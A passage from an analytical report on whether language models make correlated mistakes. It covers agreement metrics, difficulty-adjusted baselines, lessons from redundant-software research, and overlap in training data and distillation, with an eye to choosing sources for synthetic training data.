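| 5 | A | C | B |

Both models have an accuracy of 0.6 and fail on the same two questions, so their error consistency is 1. But they give the same answer on only four of the five questions, so their observed agreement is 0.8. The expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/3 = 0.413, and CAPA is (0.8 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.66. If the models had also differed on question 4, CAPA would fall to 0.32, while error consistency would stay at 1. CAPA distinguishes between models giving the same wrong answer and models merely failing on the same question, which matters when wrong answers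 become training labels.

Using probabilities keeps small differences between models from looking large. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The version without probabilities scores the question 0 because the models' top choices differ. The version with probabilities scores it 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.5, which better reflects that both models are nearly undecided.

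Goel and colleagues then calculated CAPA for 130 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This held for both sets of questions and within individual subject categories.

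Comparing only models from different developers rules out the explanation that a company's models resemble each other because it built one from another. Different companies may still have trained on the same text, or on each other's output. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest that switching to another architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive.

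Both studies find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but the studies are not fully independent because both use Hugging Face's leaderboard. The results from HELM separately support the finding. Both studies also cover an older generation of models and compare weak with strong models at one point in time, so they can't establish that errors will keep becoming more similar as models improve.

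### Forecasts of real events

Exam questions have fixed answers that may appear in training data. Forecasting should be a harder test of whether models share biases, provided the models don't already know the outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (the latter two from 2024) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

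Many of the questions had already resolved by the time the models were trained, so the models may have seen some of the answers. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models answered it correctly with more than 95% confidence, which was true of 27.1% of the questions. On the other 414, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as on the full set. The check would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen, so some leakage probably remains.

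The correlations are weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than they appear, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If two forecasters always say 50%, their errors are both +0.5 when the answer is no and both −0.5 when it is yes, so the correlation is 1. Unrelated guesses can also produce a high correlation. Suppose half of the events happen, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and two forecasters pick numbers independently of each other and of the outcome. If each set of forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.25 (a variance of 0.0625), the errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

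Spiro contrasts the models' correlations with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common bias. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community, with Brier scores (average squared error, where lower is better) between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the community.

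Averaging the three models' forecasts would still help very little, whatever the cause of the correlation. With an average correlation of 0.77, the effective number of votes is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched, the community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but movement toward the correct answer explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the result is inconclusive.

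### Why models can share mistakes and still disagree

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) emphasizes how much models differ. It used published answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to count how often two models gave different answers. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of GPQA questions. The models answered with fixed prompts and without random sampling, so chance doesn't explain the differences. The study appeared in February 2026, so it covers only earlier models.

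These figures don't contradict the high rates of agreement on errors, because the two measures have different denominators. The disagreement rate covers all questions, including the many that only one model gets right, while the rate of agreement on errors covers only questions that both get wrong. The table compares two hypothetical pairs of models answering 100 questions with ten options each. Each model answers 70 correctly.

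| | Pair with independent errors | Pair with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 60 |
| Only one right | 42 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 12 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 8 | 8 |
| Total disagreement | 50 | 28 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 11% | 60% |

The pair with shared errors disagrees on 28% of questions, well within the range that Yang and Wang found, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both models miss. Independent models with the same accuracy would disagree on 50% of questions. Two models can therefore disagree often and still have strongly correlated errors.

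In the second pair, exactly one model is right on 20 questions, so a method that could recognize the right answer would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. On another 12 questions, the models agree on a wrong answer. A filter that kept only answers on which both models agree would keep 72, and one in six of those would be wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the filter would keep 50 answers, and only one would be wrong.

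Because models disagree, the choice of a single source also affects the results. Yang and Wang had eight models score student essays from a trial of a literacy program. The original human scores had shown an effect of 0.44. Every model's scores showed a positive effect, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, two of the eight models reversed the original conclusion.

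*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a real example of both patterns. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The study attributes this gap to correlated errors, but a vote can also fall short when weaker models outvote the best one, so the gap doesn't measure correlation alone.

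### Models released in 2026

Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) provides the broadest measurement of recent models. The full pool contained 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all current in June 2026, to small open models. Chen recorded whether each model got each question right and correlated the errors between pairs of models. The number of models differed between subjects, and the science results leave out the newest reasoning models, whose answers were incomplete.

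| | Competition math | Programming | Science (GPQA, multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Average error correlation | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| At least one model right | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Every model wrong | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about two independent votes, and at 0.25 the limit is four. The figures don't show whether errors have become more correlated since 2024, because Chen measured whether models fail on the same questions and Kim and colleagues measured whether models give the same wrong answer.

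All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 math questions, so no mixture of their answers could supply a correct label for those. Chen also found that pairwise correlations understate this problem. A standard statistical model fitted to them predicts that every language model will fail on 2.1% of the questions, less than half the observed rate. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

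Question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 of the GPQA questions both with and without answer options. With options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large pool will usually guess correctly. Since most synthetic data consists of free-form answers, multiple-choice tests may make joint failure look rarer than it is. But free-form answers can also be wrong in many more ways, so models that all fail a question haven't necessarily made the same mistake.

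Choosing models from different families still reduced shared errors only a little. In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors on a mix of easier tests correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop in correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

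p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were uncorrelated, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it further, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For this comparison, they used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that the probes classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the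 correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing specific pairs makes more sense than relying on family names.

Several models can still be better than one model sampled several times. Chen found that errors in repeated answers from the single best model correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on competition math. It also depended on the models having similar accuracy. Across all 455 trios from the pool of 15, a majority vote did worse on average than the trio's best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones.

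A developer may not need labeled questions to find models that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers, ranging in generation from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. Such a program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers with a similar structure compress well together. They adjusted the results for length and the mix of characters, then used them to measure how differently two models write.

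Pairs of models that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning alone had no clear relationship with shared errors once accuracy was held fixed. Models that express different ideas in open-ended writing may therefore still make the same factual mistakes.

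Tieman and Markou then used their measure to pick panels of five models, all of which answered every question and voted. The 200 most diverse panels reached a wrong majority answer on 11.4 of every 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 for other panels of equal accuracy. They reached a correct majority answer on 72.4 of every 100, compared with 71.6 for the other panels.

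## Whether shared mistakes come from similar models or hard questions

Two models may miss the same question because they learned the same misconception, or because the question is hard for most models. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never communicate.

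They imagine picking two programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. If q(x) is the share of these programs that fail on input x, then both programs fail on x with probability q(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of q² = p² + variance of q

where p is the average failure rate. Independent failures would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if q is the same for every input, so the programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult.

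Two language models' errors can correlate because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model misses 10% of the questions in the easy half of a test and 50% in the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. Both models then miss 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones. Over the whole test, each model misses 30% of the questions and both miss 13%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, although neither model has influenced the other.

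Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, and on about 99% of inputs, no program fails. The errors of two programs correlate at only 0.03, but both programs fail about 145 times as often as independence predicts. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

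### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

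The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures at the same rates would have produced. Eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

The students worked at different universities, but in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both places. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. This made each of their four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same test only eight times. A shared misconception can therefore produce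 few joint failures, and programs can also fail together without one.

The experiment ruled out independence but did not establish why different programmers made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different programmers to the same faults. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Filtering synthetic data could have a similar effect if it removes one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones.

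### Adding question difficulty to the baseline

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues adjust their measurements of agreement for chance or accuracy, but they treat all questions as equally difficult. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan repeat both comparisons with a baseline that includes difficulty. Garg and Raghavan had both helped to establish the idea of algorithmic monoculture, Garg by working on the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan by formalizing the idea with Kleinberg.

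Their baseline is an item response model, a tool that test designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If a model has an ability of 1 and a question has a = 1, the model's chance of success is 84% when d = 0 and 16% when d = −2.

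After estimating these values, the researchers subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and test whether the remainders, called residuals, correlate between models. If two models with an ability of 1 both miss the harder question above, each residual is −0.16 and their product is only 0.03. If both miss the easier one, each residual is −0.84 and the product is 0.71. A shared miss on an easy question is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity than a shared miss on a hard question, which is expected.

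Jo, Garg and Raghavan applied this to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They treated every answer option as a separate item to track which wrong answers the models chose. The models' results were clearly correlated under the two earlier baselines and under a version of their own baseline that left out difficulty. Adding difficulty shrank the correlations substantially and turned some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

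In this analysis, however, "difficulty" includes how tempting each wrong option is. Each option has its own parameters, so if most models choose the same wrong one, the baseline can explain their agreement by that option's appeal. It doesn't distinguish options that would tempt anyone from options that tempt these models because they learned from the same text. The correlations also shrank in a version that treated each question as a single item, but that version ignores which wrong answer a model gave.

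They also prove that a sufficiently rich baseline can account for any correlation. Suppose that, for each question, the baseline gives a success probability of 1 to every model that was right and 0 to every model that was wrong. It then predicts every result perfectly, which leaves no residuals to correlate. Nobody would use a baseline this extreme, but more moderate ones also reduce the correlations. When the researchers let the item response model give each language model up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the residual correlations fell toward zero.

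A low residual correlation is therefore weak evidence that models are independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan recommend that researchers decide from theory, before looking at the results, which shared causes a baseline may explain away, and then check whether their conclusions hold under every reasonable baseline.

### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

Most language models failed the car-wash question, but most people got it right, so whether it counts as hard depends on which group we judge by. An item response model estimates a question's difficulty only from the test-takers' results.

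Estimating question difficulty from the same models' results can hide the similarity that researchers are looking for. Suppose ten identical models take a test, so that on every question either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. In an item response model fitted to these results, some questions will appear trivial and the rest nearly impossible. Difficulty will then account for all the agreement, although the models are copies of each other.

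Jo, Garg and Raghavan write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". They demonstrated this with 57 simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should make similar errors. When the researchers analyzed the forests alone, the residual correlations looked like noise. The correlations among the forests appeared only after the researchers added other types of model and 25 artificial ones whose successes were independent of each other. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM appeared unrelated when analyzed alone but correlated once other companies' models were added.

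A further theorem explains why. If the models or the questions vary little, many different combinations of ability and difficulty fit the results almost equally well, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much of the agreement is due to difficulty. More varied models and questions narrow the range of combinations that fit.

The low correlations on HELM could therefore mean that its models fail independently once we allow for difficulty, or that they are all too similar for the method to detect their similarity. To investigate, the researchers estimated two abilities for each model instead of one. On HELM, the models still fell along a single line that tracked overall accuracy, which left the question open.

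The Hugging Face results were more informative because the models formed two clusters that matched their developers, families and training pipelines better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo, Garg and Raghavan conclude that these models show some monoculture, because a baseline shouldn't discount the effects of a shared origin.

### Evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation

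Goel and colleagues had already checked whether difficulty explained their finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and calculated the average similarity in each group. It was nearly constant, rising slightly for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty didn't explain the trend. This is only a partial reply, because their measure of difficulty also comes from the models' answers, and the check concerns the link between accuracy and similarity more than the overall level of agreement.

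Another of their comparisons gives more direct evidence that training contributes to shared mistakes. The similarity (CAPA) between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Harder questions probably don't explain the rise, since the leaderboard uses the same benchmarks for both versions. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar instruction data. But they compared only a few models this way, so the size of the rise may not be typical.

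The direction of errors is another clue. If a numerical question is merely hard, some models should guess too high and others too low, though they might miss by a wide margin. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high counts as +2.

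For the median model, 91% of the variation in error was systematic, meaning that all of the model's answers to a question shared it. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Different models also tended to miss in the same direction. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

Some of this correlation is automatic, because every error is measured from the same true value. All 15 models also overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. But removing the linear trend with the size of the true answer still left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

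Fortuna and Bertalanič caution that this doesn't identify the cause. Models could share an error because they learned from similar text, because of how the question was constructed, or because the answer key is wrong. Errors in the answer key are probably a minor cause. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

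### A test that gives more weight to easy questions

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, try to separate the effect of similarity between two models from the effect of question difficulty. They estimate how hard a question is from the share of models outside the pair that miss it, so that the pair's own failures don't make the question look harder. They then use logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate each model's chance of failing at that difficulty.

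If the pair's failures are independent once difficulty is known, the chance that both fail is the product pᵢpⱼ of their individual chances. Each question contributes

(1 − d) × (both fail − pᵢpⱼ)

where d is the share of other models that failed, and "both fail" is 1 if both models in the pair failed and 0 otherwise. The average over all questions is the pair's score. Its expected value is zero under independence, and a positive score means that the models fail together more often than difficulty predicts.

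The factor 1 − d gives easy questions more weight. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of missing a question that 10% of the others missed. If both miss it, their shared failure adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 before averaging. If each has an 80% chance of missing a question that 80% of the others missed, and both miss it, their shared failure adds only 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07. The first failure counts about 12 times as much because the question's difficulty is much less likely to explain it.

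A second score tests whether two models that both fail also choose the same wrong option. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the score uses the other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two independent models would match. If those answers are spread evenly over nine wrong options, the expected rate is 11%. If eight of ten other models that failed chose the same option, the expected rate rises to 26%, so a match is weaker evidence that the two models are similar.

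Kuai and colleagues checked whether a score could have arisen by chance by simulating the results many times as if the models were independent, then correcting for the number of pairs tested. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. Llama models were strongly linked to each other, but some models from different families were also linked. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were linked, as were Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Kuai and colleagues don't claim to know why, but mention shared training signals as one possibility.

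Their method improves on raw agreement, but it still uses models to measure difficulty. If nearly all 18 models learned the same misconception, the questions it affects will look hard, and the method will discount the resulting failures. So it can detect that two models are more alike than the rest of the group, but miss what the whole group has in common. The comparison models can also include models related to the pair, which could hide part of the similarity within a family.

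### What the cause changes for training data

If all of a developer's sources give the same wrong answer, a majority vote will not remove it, whether the question was hard or the sources learned the same misconception. The cause matters when the developer considers adding another source, because a new source is useful only if it tends to be right on questions the others get wrong.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. For two kinds of source A and B, the formula becomes

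P(both fail) = p_A p_B + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same questions and negative if each tends to miss questions the other gets right. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different designs can in theory do better than independent ones. In the table, source A misses 10% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other, as in the earlier example, while source B's error rates vary.

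| B's error rate on A's easier half | B's error rate on A's harder half | Both wrong | Error correlation | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 13% | 0.19 | 87% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 0 | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | −0.19 | 95% |

B is wrong 30% of the time in every row, so an even mixture with one answer per question would always contain 30% wrong labels. The rows differ in how many questions have a correct answer for a selector to choose.

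Finding a source like the one in the last row is difficult. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested on the same questions was significantly better than a team made up of only the best model. Knight and Leveson warned that relying on chance to make programs different may not work. They noted that hardware designers instead look for common failures and change their designs to avoid them.

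A developer with some labeled questions can do something similar by testing a candidate source on the questions that all the current sources missed. The candidate will get some right by luck, so the developer should compare its accuracy with that of fresh answers from the current sources to the same questions. In the example above, if two sources with A's error rates both miss a question, a third source of the same kind would still be right 52% of the time, compared with 88% for a source with the opposite strengths.

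If the candidate does no better than the current sources, the questions may be too hard for any available model, the candidate may share the sources' misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. More model-written answers won't show which explanation is right. The developer would need a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment, such as running the code, looking up the fact or asking an expert.

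## How independent the available source models are

Test results couldn't show whether models make the same mistakes because their training overlapped, but developers' training documents offer another way to find out. Models sold under different names may have learned from the same web pages, from pages the same chatbots wrote, or directly from one another's answers.

### Overlapping pretraining data

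Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, identified training datasets from developers' own papers. OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also used Wikipedia and collections of books. The table compares an early and a later disclosure for three of these model families.

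| Family | Early disclosure | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 1: Common Crawl, C4 (a cleaned part of Common Crawl), Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange | Llama 4: public and licensed data, and information from Meta's products |
| GPT | GPT-3: Common Crawl, WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit), Wikipedia, two collections of books | GPT-4: no information |
| Phi | Phi-2: filtered Common Crawl, code, Stack Overflow, synthetic textbooks | Phi-3: public web data and synthetic data |

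Papers on models released after 2023 no longer list specific datasets, which Vu and colleagues think may be due to copyright lawsuits. The overlap in training data probably persists, because developers tend to reuse old data for new versions, but nobody outside the companies can say how large it is. Even two developers who both name Common Crawl may have taken pages from different years and filtered them differently.

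Even a partial overlap in training data gives models a common cause of error. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, any developer who trains on a broad sample of the web will probably include some of those pages.

### Machine-written text on the web

Language models wrote some of those pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the US-based Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl through a program that detects AI writing. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

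The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these pages are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, though people must have written nearly all of those pages. False alarms at that rate hardly affect an estimate of 35%, but they could account for much of the 1% that the detector found on .edu and .gov sites.

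Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to their abstract in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). Graphite, a search-marketing company, counted only articles and list-style posts. The share of these written mainly by AI has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite put it at 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026.

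These figures don't measure how much AI text ends up in training data, since developers filter what they collect and also use older material. They also don't show which models generated the pages. If a few popular chatbots generated most of them, a developer who never used another company's model to produce training data would still train on those chatbots' output.

### Open models that name their source models

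Some developers of open models disclose which models generated their synthetic data. The table lists some of the source models for two models from Hugging Face and one from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute.

| Open model | Synthetic data | Source models |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (Hugging Face) | Textbook-style pretraining text | Mixtral 8x7B |
| | General instructions and answers | Llama 3.1 405B |
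| | Rewriting and summarizing tasks | Qwen2.5-72B |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B |
| | Pairs of better and worse answers | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B |

The developers give practical reasons for their choices. Hugging Face used Qwen3-32B because some subjects had too few examples with written-out reasoning. Ai2 took its better answers from a large Qwen model and its worse ones from a tiny one because its training method relies on the difference in quality. Guha and colleagues, whose OpenThoughts data went into SmolLM3, chose QwQ-32B because it produced the best student models.

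SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 come from different organizations, but both were trained to reason partly on output from the same two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A developer who used them as two sources would be drawing indirectly on those same models in both cases.

Similarly, data from SmolLM2 isn't fully independent of data from Qwen, because SmolLM2 was trained to rewrite text partly on examples by Qwen2.5-72B. That rewriting training may have made it a good source model for Niklaus and colleagues.

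### Disputed cases of distillation

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as authorized if it happens within one company or if an open model's license permits it. The licenses of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 do. Disputes over distillation concern closed models, whose developers usually forbid competitors from training on their output. Most of the public evidence of unauthorized distillation comes from the accusers, who compete with the companies they accuse.

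According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

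The alleged numbers later grew. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The table gives the figures alleged in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
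|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

If Alibaba trained on even 1% of the exchanges attributed to it, that set would be larger than the final OpenThoughts dataset, which has 1.2 million examples. But it is easier to tell from account records who asked for the answers than how they used them. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the material in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though it has not published evidence that would let outsiders estimate how much the material affected those models.

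Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, the model name on a response is unreliable evidence of which model wrote it, and a developer who paid for answers from both Kimi and Claude might sometimes have received Claude's answers from both.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how specific claims about distillation need to be. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that the US had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public only two weeks before K3 launched. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called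 the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright doesn't cover a model's output.

Xian's argument makes it less likely that K3 depended heavily on Fable. It doesn't cover earlier Claude models, and most of the requests that Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, a different line of Claude models. The copyright point is about whether distillation is theft, but a student model could inherit its teacher's mistakes whether or not the training was legal.

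China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), writing that they "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It named no companies and gave no evidence for the second claim. Alibaba had not commented when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back.

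In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, but the published figures don't measure how common the practice is across China's AI industry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). The practice may not be universal, since ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026).

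### Inferring ancestry from outputs

When developers don't disclose their sources, researchers can look for traces of them in a model's outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), cited by Kuai and colleagues, show that student models' outputs often preserve identifiable traces of the source model. Unusual mistakes are especially informative because few unrelated models will make the same one, while many will give the same right answer.

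Suppose models trained on D's output give a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and unrelated models of similar ability give it 2% of the time. If a new model gives that answer, the odds that it was trained on D's output rise by a factor of ten. Three such answers raise the odds by a factor of a thousand if they are independent evidence. But if the mistake is common on the web and unrelated models make it 15% of the time, one match raises the odds by only a third. The result therefore depends on finding comparison models that are unrelated to D, which is difficult because most developers don't disclose their data.

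Even a strong match doesn't show how it came about. Model A may have trained on B's output, B on A's, or both on a third model's output or the same web pages. A model that introduces itself as another company's assistant could have picked this up from chat transcripts that users posted online. The mistakes of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 are almost identical, so a common origin seems very likely, but the answers alone don't show what it was.

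The links that Kuai and colleagues found between families have the same limitation. Besides the links among recent American models, they found links between DeepSeek V2.5 and both Gemini 1.5 and Qwen 1.5. They add that such links may change as companies update their models.

They also found fewer links between open and closed models than among closed ones. This is some evidence against the idea that open models mostly copy closed ones, but it is weak evidence about more recent models, because DeepSeek V2.5 and Qwen 1.5 came out in 2024, well before the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

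### Three families with one ancestor

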